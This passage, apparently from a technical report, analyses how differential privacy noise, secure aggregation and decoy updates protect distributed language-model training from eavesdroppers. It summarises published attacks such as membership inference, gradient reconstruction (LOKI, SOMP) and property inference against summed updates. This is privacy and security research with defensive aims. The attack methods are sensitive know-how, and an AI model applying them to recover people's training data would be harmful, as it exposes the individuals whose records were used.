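In a ring, the sites could draw identical noise from a shared seed and each add it after the all-reduce, which would keep their copies of the model identical. However, everything sent over the links, including the finished totals, would be without noise.

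Each site can instead add a share of the noise before it sends anything. The variance of a sum of independent random numbers is the sum of their variances. *DP-Hype* (2025), a paper on choosing training settings across several data owners, points out that if each of n sites adds noise with variance σ²/n, the total noise has variance σ². With four sites, each share has a quarter of the variance and therefore half the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. Someone who taps one upload faces a noise multiplier of 0.307 instead of 0.614.

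Alternatively, each site can add the full amount of noise. Each upload is then protected against interception by the intended noise multiplier of 0.614, but the noise in the sum has four times the intended variance. This doubles its standard deviation, giving a multiplier of 1.228.

| Where the noise enters | Multiplier on one site's upload | Multiplier on the aggregate |
|---|---|---|
| At the aggregator | 0 | 0.614 |
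| In quarter shares at four sites | 0.307 | 0.614 |
| In full at each of four sites | 0.614 | 1.228 |

Halving the noise on the uploads can make it much easier to tell whether a particular record was used. Suppose an attacker knows every other gradient in a step and has to guess whether one record was in the batch, when both answers are equally likely beforehand. If that record's gradient has the maximum length, the best possible guess is right 79% of the time at a noise multiplier of 0.614 and 95% of the time at 0.307.

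The effect on ε over a whole run can be larger still. Unless the noise multiplier is well below 1, the theorem of Abadi and colleagues suggests that halving the noise would double ε, because the noise required is inversely proportional to ε. A multiplier of 0.614 is enough for ε = 2 only because each sequence is so rarely in a batch, and at 0.307 a single appearance can reveal that the sequence was in the batch. For a run with VaultGemma's batch size, dataset and number of steps, a rough calculation gives an ε of 15 or more for one site's upload.

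Adding the full noise at every site avoids this, but the model is then trained on a noisier sum. McKenna and colleagues found that the effect on learning depends mainly on the noise-batch ratio, which is the noise multiplier divided by the batch size. Full noise at four sites doubles this ratio. The developer could bring the ratio back down by doubling the batch size, but this takes more computation and makes each record more likely to be in a batch.

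More generally, a message that combines k of n equal shares has a multiplier of σ × √(k/n). In a ring of four sites, each link first carries a block from one site, then a partial sum from two sites and then one from three, with multipliers of 0.307, 0.434 and 0.532. Only the finished totals have the full 0.614. If each site contains several clusters, the multiplier depends on how many shares the site combines before the data leave the building. Rangwala, Sinnott and Buyya (2025), in *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning*, analyse this effect for groups of different sizes. A group's total contains the noise of all its members, so members of larger groups have more protection from someone who sees only that total.

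The noise shares must also be independent. Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, warn against having all participants generate the same noise from a shared seed, because any curious participant could then remove it. If two sites added identical shares, a wiretapper who intercepted both uploads could also cancel the noise by subtracting one from the other.

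### A guarantee for each site's own messages

In *Private Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server*, Lowy and Razaviyayn (2021) define a form of differential privacy that applies directly to what each site sends. In their example, hospitals train a model together, and patients trust their own hospital with their records but not the server or the other hospitals. They therefore require all the messages from each hospital to be differentially private with respect to each of its records. They call this inter-silo record-level differential privacy, where a silo is one of the participating organisations.

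For any two versions of one site's dataset that differ in a single record, the full transcript of messages the site sends during training must satisfy the (ε, δ) inequality, whatever the other sites send. One site's guarantee therefore does not depend on noise from another.

This matches the position of a wiretapper on a developer's links, where the training data are safe inside the building and the risk begins at the cable leaving it. Lowy and Razaviyayn describe the server and the other hospitals as possible "adversarial eavesdroppers". An outsider who taps every upload learns nothing further about a record if only one site uses it, because the other sites' messages depend on it only through outputs that are already protected. The returned weights are also protected, since the aggregator calculates them from protected messages.

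To meet this requirement, each site averages the gradients of some randomly chosen records, adds its own noise and sends the result. The noise has to be large enough to protect that site alone, so every site adds the full amount. The definition also compares datasets in which one record has been replaced, whereas DP-SGD usually compares datasets with and without one record. Kairouz and colleagues note that a replacement counts as a removal and an addition, which doubles ε, so figures from the two kinds of analysis are not directly comparable.

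The additional noise is largely unavoidable. For convex loss functions, which have no separate valleys for training to get stuck in, Lowy and Razaviyayn prove upper and lower limits on the error. When all sites draw their data from the same source, the part of the error that comes from privacy is proportional to

√d / (ε × n × √N)

d is the number of weights, n the number of records at each site and N the number of sites. If the noise only had to protect the combined data, √N would become N. With four sites, the stricter requirement therefore doubles this part of the error, just as full noise at each of four sites doubles the standard deviation of the sum. The upper and lower limits match up to logarithmic factors, so a better algorithm could not remove much of the difference.

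Neural networks have non-convex loss functions. *Private Non-Convex Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server* (2022) extends the approach to such losses, and *Private Heterogeneous Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server Revisited* (2024) returns to convex losses with algorithms that need fewer rounds of communication. Both still require each site's messages to be private on their own.

A record-level guarantee doesn't hide what a site's data are like as a whole. An eavesdropper might still learn that one site trains mostly on computer code, for example. Rangwala and colleagues want to protect this kind of information, such as how common a diagnosis is at one hospital, so they use a site's whole dataset as the privacy unit. Each site clips its entire update to length C, then adds noise to the clipped update.

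With only a few sites, this would leave very little to learn from. For a model with one billion weights and a multiplier of 0.614, the noise has a length of about 19,000 × C. The sum of a batch of 500,000 clipped gradients can be as long as 500,000 × C, but the sum of four clipped site updates can be at most 4 × C long. A developer with a handful of sites can therefore realistically protect individual records, but not the general character of a site's data.

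### Many local steps between exchanges

The number of local steps affects the two privacy units differently. If a site clips its whole update and adds noise once before sending it, Rangwala and colleagues count one release per exchange, no matter how many local steps produced the update.

That approach doesn't work for individual records. A record may be in several of a site's batches between exchanges, and Heikkilä points out that its clipped gradients could then add up to S × C over S local steps. If the site added noise only at the end, and enough for this worst case, it would need 500 times as much after 500 steps, although a randomly chosen record would hardly ever be in all 500 batches. A record also affects later steps indirectly, because it changes the weights they start from.

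The site should instead use DP-SGD for every local step. Each step then has its own noise and counts towards ε. The update the site sends is computed from these noised steps, so the guarantee covers it.

DiLoCo therefore reduces communication without improving the proven guarantee. If a site takes 10,000 local steps, the analysis counts 10,000 releases, whether the site sends an update after every step or every 500 steps. An eavesdropper on a DiLoCo upload sees the combined effect of 500 steps and probably learns less than from 500 separate gradients, but the general analysis does not account for this.

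### Noise shares under masks

If each site adds only a share of the noise, the individual uploads have too little protection, while adding the full amount at every site makes the total noisier than it needs to be. Secure aggregation can avoid both problems by masking the individual updates so that nobody outside the sites sees one on its own. Kairouz and colleagues explain that one participant's noise is typically too weak to give a meaningful guarantee, but the combined noise in the sum is sufficient.

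Each site clips, rounds and adds its noise share before it applies the masks. In the earlier example, three sites had updates of 5, 7 and 2 and sent the masked messages 4, 5 and 5. Suppose their noise shares are +1, −2 and 0. They then send 5, 3 and 5, and the total is 13 instead of 14. Someone who intercepts all the uploads and adds them up gets 13, which includes all three noise shares.

With four sites, an eavesdropper therefore learns nothing useful from a single upload, but this protection now depends on the masks being secure. The noise still protects the total, at the full multiplier of 0.614.

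Masks work with whole numbers, but ordinary Gaussian noise takes fractional values, so Kairouz and colleagues use a discrete Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution over whole numbers. The sum of several discrete Gaussians is not exactly a discrete Gaussian, so they had to prove that the difference is negligible. For two shares with a variance of 3 each, the logarithms of the probabilities differ by less than one part in a trillion. Rounding can also lengthen an update slightly, so their analysis adjusts the noise. In their experiments, fewer than 16 bits per number gave nearly the same accuracy as adding noise centrally.

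Heikkilä extended the combination of secure aggregation and differential privacy to many local steps. If each of N sites takes S steps of DP-SGD with a noise multiplier of σ/√N, and secure aggregation reveals only the sum of their updates, the privacy guarantee is at least as strong as if every step had used the full multiplier σ. Before this, developers generally had to have sites exchange updates after every step for the sites' combined noise to protect individual records.

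Heikkilä's proof assumes that each site's update is a plain sum of noised gradients, with the same learning rate at every site. Douillard and colleagues ran DiLoCo's local steps with a version of Adam, which rescales each gradient according to that site's earlier ones. The theorem as stated doesn't cover such updates. A guarantee for each site's own messages would still cover them, because Adam only processes gradients that are already noised.

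Noise shares also protect less when someone knows one of them or when one is missing. Heikkilä notes that a curious participant can subtract its own noise from the total. With four sites, this leaves three shares and a multiplier of 0.532. Each site could compensate by adding a third of the intended variance instead of a quarter, which would raise the multiplier of the total to 0.709. With two sites, each would need to add the full variance. An outside wiretapper can't subtract any share because it knows none of them, so the correction matters mainly to a developer that distrusts one of its sites.

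When a site drops out, the total also loses that site's noise. Repeating the exchange without that site is risky too, because a late message from it again lets someone subtract one total from the other. If the other sites reused their noise, the difference is the late site's update with only its own share of the noise, a multiplier of 0.307. If they drew fresh noise, the subtraction is less precise, but their updates have gone out twice and the developer must count both releases.

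The sites could avoid these problems by generating the noise jointly under encryption, so that no site knows any part of it. *Secure Noise Sampling for Differentially Private Collaborative Learning* (Franzese, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does this 230 times faster than the previous best. With 16 participants, the method takes 0.06 seconds and 11.59 MB of communication to generate one random number. A model with one billion weights needs a billion of these numbers in every training step, and generating them one after another would take almost two years and about 11.6 million gigabytes of traffic. Sites training a large language model would therefore still have to add their own shares of the noise.

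## Whether noise or decoy updates can hide the model itself

The differential privacy guarantee doesn't cover the weights, and the noise doesn't hide them as a side effect either. Noise changes every number that crosses the link, but the sites train on those noised numbers too.

### Noise that stays in the aggregate

In the earlier DiLoCo example, a weight started at 1.00 and the sites' average change was 0.15. Suppose noise adds 0.02 to the average. The sites then compute

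v′ = 1.00 + 0.7 × 0.17 = 1.119

w′ = 1.119 + 0.9 × (1.119 − 1.00) = 1.2261

Without noise, the new weight would have been 1.1995, but no site has that value. An eavesdropper who records 0.17 and does the same calculation also gets 1.2261, the weight the developer is using.

The same holds over a whole run for an eavesdropper who can follow every round. More noise degrades the stolen copy and the developer's model by exactly the same amount. *ModShift* (Kherani and Mitra, 2025) likewise notes that secure aggregation and differential privacy protect users' data but not the global model.

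### Noise that the sites remove

The developer would gain an advantage if the sites could subtract the noise on arrival and an eavesdropper couldn't. The sites could do this by generating the noise from a shared secret seed, but that is encryption, since a stream cipher also combines a message with pseudorandom numbers that the receiver can remove. Gaussian noise would also be a poor mask, because a noised value is usually still close to the true one, whereas a mask drawn uniformly from all possible values hides the true value completely.

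The sites could instead send the noise itself over a secret channel. Kherani and Mitra test this as a baseline and point out the drawback that the noise is as long as the update. The sites could therefore use the same channel to send the update itself.

One method needs to keep only one number per update secret. In one version, a participant with the update (0.10, 0.15, 0.20) subtracts the mean, 0.15, from every entry, then sends (−0.05, 0, 0.05) openly and 0.15 secretly. An eavesdropper can't tell this update from (0.40, 0.45, 0.50), which would produce the same open message. In a simulation with 100 participants and a linear model of 60 weights, the method misled an eavesdropper who intercepted every upload more than noise did. In *MaxModShift*, Kherani and Mitra (2026) choose the shifts to mislead the eavesdropper as much as possible. The eavesdropper's final loss was roughly four orders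 of magnitude higher with these shifts than with noise.

The method is unlikely to protect a large model, because it hides only one number per update, however many weights the model has. All the shifts point in one fixed direction, which the analysis assumes the eavesdropper knows. If the eavesdropper started from the right weights, their final copy is wrong only by an unknown multiple of that direction, apart from any noise on the line. They could try different multiples until the model worked. Kherani and Mitra also report that some of their original shifts hardly changed the loss on a task of recognising handwritten digits.

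### What the eavesdropper still needs

Without a download of the weights, an eavesdropper needs the starting weights, the optimiser's rule and state, and a recording of every round.

The starting weights matter less in runs that use AdamW, a widely used version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives the factor that multiplies the weights as 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ, the weight decay, is typically 0.1. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (2024) shows that the weights are therefore a moving average of past updates, in which old contributions fade.

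An error in the eavesdropper's starting weights fades in the same way if the eavesdropper replays the true gradients. If the learning rate falls steadily from 0.001 to zero over 100,000 steps, only about 0.7% of the error would remain at the end. With a tenth of that learning rate, 61% would remain, so secret starting weights would still offer some protection.

The optimiser's state is easier to recover because it consists of running averages of recent gradients. With the settings used in *LACCO* (2026), a study of training with infrequent exchanges, less than 1% of the old averages remains after 100 steps.

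An eavesdropper's errors don't fade this way when sites exchange DiLoCo weight changes, because each site has already included the shrinkage in the change it sends. If the eavesdropper's copy of a weight starts 0.3 too high, it stays 0.3 too high. Missing a round also has a lasting effect. With an outer learning rate of 0.7 and a momentum of 0.9, momentum carries each change forward until it has moved the weights by seven times its size, so an eavesdropper who treats a missed change as zero ends up wrong by that amount.

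The optimiser's rule is the easiest part to guess. *LACCO* tried six outer learning rates and three momentum values, or 18 combinations. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, standard DiLoCo worked best with learning rates between 0.5 and 1.1 and momentum values between 0.7 and 0.9. An eavesdropper could replay one recording with each plausible combination and keep the model that predicts text best. *AutoLoCo* (2026) lets the outer settings change from one exchange to the next, which would make the search larger. A developer who kept the settings secret to prevent this would be using them as a weak encryption key.

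### When the eavesdropper sees only one upload

An eavesdropper on a single upload doesn't have the aggregate, the other sites' changes, or the noise in those changes. The noise makes their estimate of the next weights less precise, but not having the other sites' changes may be a much bigger obstacle.

*On Model Protection in Federated Learning against Eavesdropping Attacks* (Maity and Chakrabarti, 2025) tested this case without noise. Eight clients trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and an eavesdropper intercepted about half of one client's uploads. The client's model reached 55% to 63% accuracy. The eavesdropper's copy reached about 10%, no better than guessing, or 20% to 30% if it started from the client's model. In one setting, intercepting every upload raised the copy's accuracy only from about 12% to 13%.

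The eavesdropper failed because the client began each round from a new server model that the eavesdropper never saw. Maity and Chakrabarti prove that when the eavesdropper intercepts the uploads perfectly, its remaining error depends only on the starting weights and the unseen differences between the client's model and the server's. Their eavesdropper did not try to estimate these differences, so one that did might do better.

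The protection fails if the client uploads its full weights, because intercepting one upload then reveals its model. It also fails if the tap can read the weights the server returns, and a tap on a cable between two buildings would probably capture traffic in both directions.

Maity and Chakrabarti also conclude that sending only changes to the weights protects the model better than differential privacy does. However, their clients with differential privacy sent full weights, while the others sent changes without noise, so the comparison doesn't show how much protection noise would add if clients sent only changes. The noise was also weak, with an ε of 100, because stronger privacy greatly reduced the accuracy of the client's model.

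### Hiding the answer to a search

A separate line of theory does try to hide the learned model. It began with a simple search problem, which *Optimal query complexity for private sequential learning against eavesdropping* (2019) analyses. A learner wants to find an unknown number between 0 and 1. It submits guesses, called queries, and learns each time whether the number is higher or lower. An adversary sees every query but none of the answers. The queries in an ordinary binary search close in on the number and reveal it to the adversary, so the learner has to add misleading queries.

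*Learner-Private Convex Optimization* (Xu, Xu and Yang, 2021) extends this to finding the lowest point of an unknown convex function, a curve with a single valley. The answer to each query is now the slope of the curve at the queried point. In federated learning, the query corresponds to the weights a server sends out, and the answer corresponds to the gradient that comes back. The adversary might be a participant who receives the weights but doesn't see the other participants' gradients.

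Their definition requires that the learner always find the lowest point to within a/2, and that the adversary have at most a 1/L probability of finding it to within b/2. The letters a and b replace the paper's ε and δ, which have other meanings in differential privacy. A larger L gives more privacy but requires more queries.

The overhead depends on what the adversary knows beforehand. In the minimax version, the adversary needs a method that works for every possible function. Always guessing 0.3, for example, doesn't count because it fails when the function's lowest point is elsewhere. In the Bayesian version, the function comes from a known probability distribution, and the adversary only has to succeed often enough on average.

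| Version | Approximate number of queries |
|---|---|
| No privacy | log₂(1/a) |
| Minimax | 2L + log₂(b/a) |
| Bayesian | L × log₂(b/a) |

The minimax formula applies when L is at least log₂(1/b). The Bayesian formula omits smaller terms and a constant that depends on the distribution. For a = 0.000001, b = 0.001 and L = 10, the learner needs about 20 queries without privacy, 30 under the minimax formula and 100 under the Bayesian formula.

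In the minimax version, the learner checks L widely spaced places with two queries each. The slopes at the two points show whether the lowest point lies between them. If it does, the learner has its answer but continues with the queries it would have made otherwise. The queries are therefore identical for at least L different functions, so the adversary can't tell which place contains the lowest point. Xu and colleagues call this arguably the weakest guarantee, because the adversary may still succeed for most functions.

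In the Bayesian version, the learner picks L regions that are equally likely to contain the lowest point. It searches the region that contains the real lowest point and, in the same way, searches for an invented one in each of the others. This takes roughly L times as much work as a single search.

*Optimal Query Complexity of Secure Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Tang, Ho and Liu, 2021) studies a related problem in which the gradients may be noisy and the adversary again sees only the queries. None of these bounds applies directly to neural networks, because their loss isn't convex.

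### Switching between learning and misleading

*Controlling Federated Learning for Covertness* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2023) adapts the idea to neural networks. The server keeps two sets of weights, one real and one decoy, and sends clients one of them each round. The eavesdropper poses as a client and sees these weights but not the clients' combined response. They can sort the weights they receive into two sequences but don't know which is real, so they choose the longer one. The server must therefore send the decoy in most rounds.

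The server also has to choose when to learn, because the number of available clients varies and some rounds are more useful than others. It incurs a privacy penalty each time it sends the real weights, and another penalty for any updates it hasn't completed by the end. Jain and Krishnamurthy prove that, under their assumptions, the best policy is to learn when the number of useful updates still needed is at or above a threshold, and to mislead otherwise. The threshold depends on how many clients are available. In their tests, it was lower when more clients were available, so the server learned more often in those rounds.

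The method was tested on a language model that classifies comments as toxic or not. The model trained with 20 clients for 45 rounds and needed 16 successful updates.

| Situation | Server's accuracy | Eavesdropper's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Server completes its real training first | 82–84% | 83% |
| Threshold policy, eavesdropper has no data | 81% | 52% |
| Threshold policy, eavesdropper has a small public dataset | 81% | 69% |

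The validation set was balanced, so 52% is close to guessing. In the last case, only 10% of the eavesdropper's examples were toxic. The server had access to these examples and trained the decoy on them, so the decoy performed well when the eavesdropper tested it but less well on other comments.

*Structured Reinforcement Learning for Incentivized Stochastic Covert Optimization* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2024) added payments that encourage clients to contribute more data. With 45 successful updates in 100 rounds, the server reached 90% accuracy and the eavesdropper 54%. When the server didn't hide its training, the eavesdropper reached 89%. The eavesdropper still couldn't see the responses.

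### A tap that sees both directions

Xu and colleagues state that the privacy of their method relies on the adversary not knowing the answers. This assumption fails on the links between a developer's sites. The learner computes its result from the answers, so an adversary who also sees them can do the same calculation.

Decoy weights have a similar problem, because someone who sees the weights and the gradients can check which weights follow the gradients and ignore the rest. Suppose a weight is 1.00, the returned gradient is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1. A real weight should next be 0.95, but one of the decoys that Jain and Krishnamurthy suggest moves in the opposite direction, to 1.05. A decoy that followed real gradients would pass this check, but it might then be a working model worth stealing.

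The developer could train the decoy on poor data, but the eavesdropper could test both models on ordinary text. Jain and Krishnamurthy leave out eavesdroppers who have all the training data, because such eavesdroppers could train the model themselves. That reasoning doesn't hold for a frontier model, because an eavesdropper may have plenty of text for testing but far too little computing power for training.

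Decoys would also add a lot of overhead. The two toxicity experiments used 2.8 and 2.2 rounds for every successful update, although some of the extra rounds were failed attempts to learn. If a large run needed 2.8 times as many rounds and the sites did the full computation in each, 100 days of training would become 280. The sites could save computation by sending invented gradients in the decoy rounds, but the extra traffic would remain. The sites would also need a secret signal to know which rounds were real.

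Jain and Krishnamurthy also assume that the server can send the final weights over a secure but much costlier channel. A developer whose sites share keys already has a secure channel and could use it for every update, not only the final weights. With decoys, the eavesdropper gets both the real model and the decoy and can try each one.

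## Experiments on what a summed update still reveals about training data

The proofs for secure aggregation set no limit on what the sum of the updates reveals about the training data, so several research teams have measured it. The observer in their experiments is usually a curious server, but the results also apply to a wiretapper who has the sum and the current weights.

### Average leakage in bits

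*How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured leakage as mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A message that always reports a coin toss correctly carries one bit of information about it, while one that is right 75% of the time carries 0.19 bits.

For a single exchange of gradients, they proved that the sum reveals at most this many bits about one participant's update:

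d* × [C / ((N − 1) × B) + ½ × log₂(N / (N − 1))]

N is the number of participants, B is the number of examples in each participant's batch, and C is a constant that depends on the gradients. d* is the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary, and can be much smaller than the number of weights.

In the second term, the other participants' updates count as noise. If all updates vary equally, this noise has N − 1 times the variance of the update the observer wants to learn, and the term is the most information that can get through Gaussian noise of that strength. The first term accounts for gradients that aren't Gaussian, and it shrinks as the batches grow.

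| Participants | Second term, in bits per direction |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.037 |
| 50 | 0.015 |

With four sites and gradients that vary in a billion directions, the bound's second term alone would allow 26 megabytes of leakage per exchange, regardless of batch size. This is only an upper limit, so the true figure could be far lower. The proof also assumes that all participants draw their data from the same source, and its assumptions about gradient noise may not hold for many common neural networks.

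In experiments, Elkordy and colleagues trained image classifiers with at most about 90,000 weights on handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10), with 2 to 50 simulated participants. They repeated the same round many times and used a separate neural network to estimate the mutual information between the summed update and one participant's batch. With batches of 32 images and more than 20 participants, the sum revealed less than 2% of the information in a batch of digits and less than 5% for photographs. When they increased the batch size from 16 to 256, the leakage fell from about 4% for digits and 12% for photographs to below 1% for both.

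The percentages seem to reflect what an attacker can do. The team also ran a reconstruction attack on the summed update. As they added participants, the quality of the recovered images fell at almost the same rate as the mutual information.

The estimates are less convincing for very large groups. In a test with almost no added noise, the estimated leakage fell from 0.234% with 2 participants to 0.046% with 1,000, a factor of five. The bound falls by a factor of several hundred over the same range, so either the bound is very loose for two participants or the estimates are unreliable when the leakage is small.

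### What an average can miss

A small percentage of the information in a batch may still be a lot of information about one example. Elkordy and colleagues estimated that a CIFAR-10 photograph contains 1,403 bits, so 5% of the information in a batch of 32 is about 2,200 bits, more than one photograph contains. The average doesn't show whether the sum reveals a little about every photograph or everything about one.

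*Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr, 2024) examines whether, in the worst case, the other participants' updates could provide differential privacy in place of added noise. It begins with a counterexample from the 2022 paper. Four participants send updates, and the last quarter of the entries is zero for everyone except participant 4, as in (3, −1, 2, 0), (−2, 4, 1, 0), (1, 2, −3, 0) and (2, −1, 1, 5).

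The sum is (4, 4, 1, 5), and its last entry comes from participant 4 alone. If changing one of this participant's records turns the 5 into a 6, anyone who sees the sum can tell the two cases apart with certainty, so the sum does not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε. This pattern could occur in a language model's updates if some of the model's weights belong to a rare word that appears in only one participant's text.

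Elkordy and colleagues considered such patterns very unlikely in practice, but Zhang and colleagues proved that the guarantee also fails in much less extreme cases. The other gradients can hide a record only if some combination of them could produce any gradient that the record might have. Suppose a model has two weights and all the other gradients are multiples of (1, 1). Their sum lies on one line, and a record with the gradient (1, 0) moves it off that line.

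This failure is very likely in large models because there are too few gradients to cover every direction in the weights. A batch of 500,000 sequences can cover at most one in 2,000 directions of a model with a billion weights. Ordinary random batches fail even if the directions match, because a finite dataset can produce only a finite number of sums, and changing a record can produce a sum that was impossible before.

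Zhang and colleagues conclude that participants still need to add noise. They tried adding it only in directions where the other updates vary too little, but this gives a guarantee only if each example also gets a random Gaussian weight in the batch. In tests with 50 participants on MNIST, the method was more accurate than ordinary DP-SGD. However, it took the most computation of the three methods compared and was less accurate than adding noise to gradients computed from each participant's whole dataset.

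### Guessing which update is in the sum

A failed guarantee doesn't mean a practical attack exists. Researchers often test whether one does with membership inference, which *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) defines as determining whether a specific record was in the training data. The possible attackers listed in this survey include the server, the clients and eavesdroppers. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026), a study of combining medical data across institutions, describes an attack that guesses membership from how well a person's data fits the combined result. Donors whose cells went into that result tend to fit it slightly better than other people do.

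*Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Ngo, Östman and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of membership inference in which the attacker has two candidate updates and must decide which one a client sent. The experiments simulated 100 clients, of whom 60, 70 or 90 took part in the first round of training. The attack has three steps.

1. The attacker simulates 25,000 client updates to learn their average and how their entries vary together.
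2. From a large sample, the attacker picks the two candidate updates that are easiest to tell apart.
3. The attacker subtracts each candidate from the sum and checks which remainder looks more like a typical sum of the other clients' updates.

On a dataset of census records, with a model of only 210 weights, the attacker could keep both the false positive and false negative rates to about 0.5%. These results rule out a guarantee with ε = 7 unless δ is above 0.1, which is far too high to be useful. The attack worked even better on handwritten digits, where the model had 7,850 weights. Increasing the number of participants from 60 to 90 made little difference.

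Each additional weight gives the attacker more information. In a simplified version of the problem, Ngo and colleagues measure how far apart the two candidates can be, relative to the noise from the other updates. This distance is at least 2√(d/n) for a model with d weights and n other participants. At a distance of 5, an attacker can guess correctly more than 99% of the time. A billion weights and three other participants would give a distance of about 36,500.

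These results don't contradict the low percentages in the mutual information experiments, because choosing between two known updates takes only one bit of information. The test also strongly favours the attacker. A wiretapper would need a site's whole batch to compute one candidate update, and would then already have the text.

The masks protect a single upload. Choi and colleagues ran membership inference on individual masked models trained on CIFAR-10, and about 50% of the records the attacker identified as training data were in the training set, which is no better than guessing. Without masks, the figure was as high as 70%.

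### Recovering the examples themselves

Unlike membership inference, a reconstruction attack does not require the attacker to already have a candidate record. *LOKI* (Zhao, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, in which the attacker starts with random data, computes the gradient it would produce in the current model, and adjusts the data until this gradient matches the real one. An outsider with access to the model and the gradients can do this.

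Recovering data with this method gets harder as the batch grows, because there is more data to find and the gradient doesn't depend on the order of the examples. Zhao and colleagues report that the method failed for batches of more than 48 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Another method could separate at most 1,024 images from a sum of gradients.

Text from small batches is easier to recover. *SOMP* (2026) presents an attack on language models and tests it on GPT-2 with a set of film reviews. In one test, the attacker saw the update after 10 passes over the local data in batches of 4. The recovered text scored 95 out of 100 for overlap with the original words and 94 for overlap with pairs of neighbouring words. After only 2 passes, the scores were 99 and 98, so many local steps offered little protection in these tests.

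A dishonest aggregator can do much more by altering the model before sending it out. In LOKI, the server sends each client a differently modified model, so that each client's images affect different weights and the clients' contributions stay separate in the sum. With 100 clients and 64 images each, Zhao and colleagues recovered 5,290 of the 6,400 images in a single round and could tell which client each came from. Earlier methods had recovered less than 1% in comparable tests.

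A passive eavesdropper can't do this because the attack only works if the sites train the altered models, and listening doesn't change what they receive. An attacker who could replace the weights in transit might try it, but the developer can prevent this with link encryption that also detects altered messages. The developer could also check the model's structure, since it controls the software at every site.

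### Many rounds of training

An observer who sees only summed updates may be able to separate the participants' updates by comparing sums from different rounds, if the group keeps changing. Suppose three participants' updates for one weight stay close to 5, 7 and 2. The sum is 14 when all three take part, 12 without the third and 9 without the first, so the observer can work out all three updates by subtraction. Real updates change from round to round, so this requires many rounds and reveals only what stays fairly constant about each participant.

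*Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023), by Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz, uses this effect to infer properties of one client's data and shows that simple linear models can do this using only the sums. Zhao and colleagues describe other attacks that separate whole updates or models. One of them needs many rounds and extra information about who took part.

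Training sites usually take part in every round, so comparing their sums reveals little. In the example, every sum would be 14. Outages would create some differences, as would changes in the sites' token shares, but an eavesdropper would need to know the shares to use those changes. Even an eavesdropper who separated the sites' contributions would mainly learn which site contributed what, which is the least valuable of the developer's secrets.

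Leakage about the data accumulates over rounds even when the group of participants stays the same. Elkordy and colleagues found that it grew in proportion to the number of rounds in which participants trained on the same data. Choosing a different subset of participants in each round exposes each one less often, but leaves fewer others to hide its update. A developer with only three or four sites can't leave many out of a round. It may benefit more from using each document only once or twice, since fewer sums would then contain that document's gradient.

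An eavesdropper on DiLoCo's return traffic also sees the weights change over time. *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (2025) tests a similar attack on language models that several organisations fine-tune together. Comparing successive versions of the shared model, with some relevant information about the data, let one organisation increase leakage by 21.4% for an 8-billion-weight Llama model. Larger models leaked more, and the defences reduced leakage somewhat but made the models perform worse. The attack could also work against a fixed set of sites, because it doesn't require the group to change. However, it depends on what the model memorises, and a document that appears once in a large pretraining run may be memorised less than one in a small fine-tuning dataset.

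### Scaling up to a frontier run

A frontier run differs from these experiments in several ways, and the differences don't all affect leakage in the same direction.

| Feature of a frontier run | Likely effect on leakage | Closest tests |
|---|---|---|
| Three or four sites | Raises it | 2 to 50 participants, small image models |
| Very large batches | Lowers it | Up to 256 images per participant |
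| Billions of weights | Raises it | Fine-tuning with 8 billion weights |
| The same sites in every round | Makes sites harder to separate | Attacks that rely on changing groups |
| Hundreds of local steps | Unclear | Up to 20 passes over small datasets |
| Each document used about once | Probably lowers it | None of these experiments |

Summing the updates of a few sites adds little to the protection that large batches already give. If four sites split a batch of 500,000 sequences evenly, each site's upload mixes the gradients of 125,000 sequences. Secure aggregation hides that upload in a sum over all 500,000, only four times as many. In federated learning with phones, by contrast, the sum may mix hundreds of users who each contribute very little data.

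A batch of this size is almost 500 times as large as the 1,024 images that the separation method described by Zhao and colleagues could handle. Recovering ordinary text from it looks very difficult for a passive eavesdropper, although images and text differ too much for an exact comparison. Checking for a known document could be easier, because an eavesdropper with the current weights could compute the gradient of a suspected sequence, such as a page from a particular book, and look for it in the sum.

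A rough calculation similar to that of Ngo and colleagues gives a distance of √(d*/m) between the sums with and without one sequence, where m is the number of sequences in the batch and d* is the number of directions in which gradients vary equally. For m = 500,000 and a billion directions, the distance is about 45, and an eavesdropper could almost always tell whether the sequence was included. With only a million directions, the distance is 1.4, and they would be right about 76% of the time. They would also need a good model of how the gradients of ordinary text vary, which is hard to estimate for so many weights. The result therefore depends heavily on how real gradients vary, which the small image experiments can't settle.

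The evidence on whether more local steps reveal more about the training data is mixed. Elkordy and colleagues found that more passes over the local data increased the mutual information, perhaps because each update became more specific to its participant's data. In *SOMP*, recovery became slightly worse between 2 and 10 passes. Both experiments made repeated passes over small datasets, whereas a DiLoCo site may process new text at each of 500 steps, so its update would combine far more examples.

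Some passages appear many times in web text. If a batch contains 100 copies of a passage, its gradient counts 100 times in the sum and is much easier to detect. None of these experiments combined a language model, a few fixed sites, batches of hundreds of thousands of sequences and duplicated text.

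## Training runs that measure the cost of differential privacy

The experiments on summed updates leave it unclear how much a wiretapper could learn about the text in a frontier training run. Differential privacy would limit the leakage in any case, but its noise makes the model worse, and the developer has to use more computation to recover part of the lost performance. To measure these effects, researchers at Google trained many small models at different noise levels to find a general rule, then used it to plan the training of a language model with one billion weights.

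### Predicting the loss under noise

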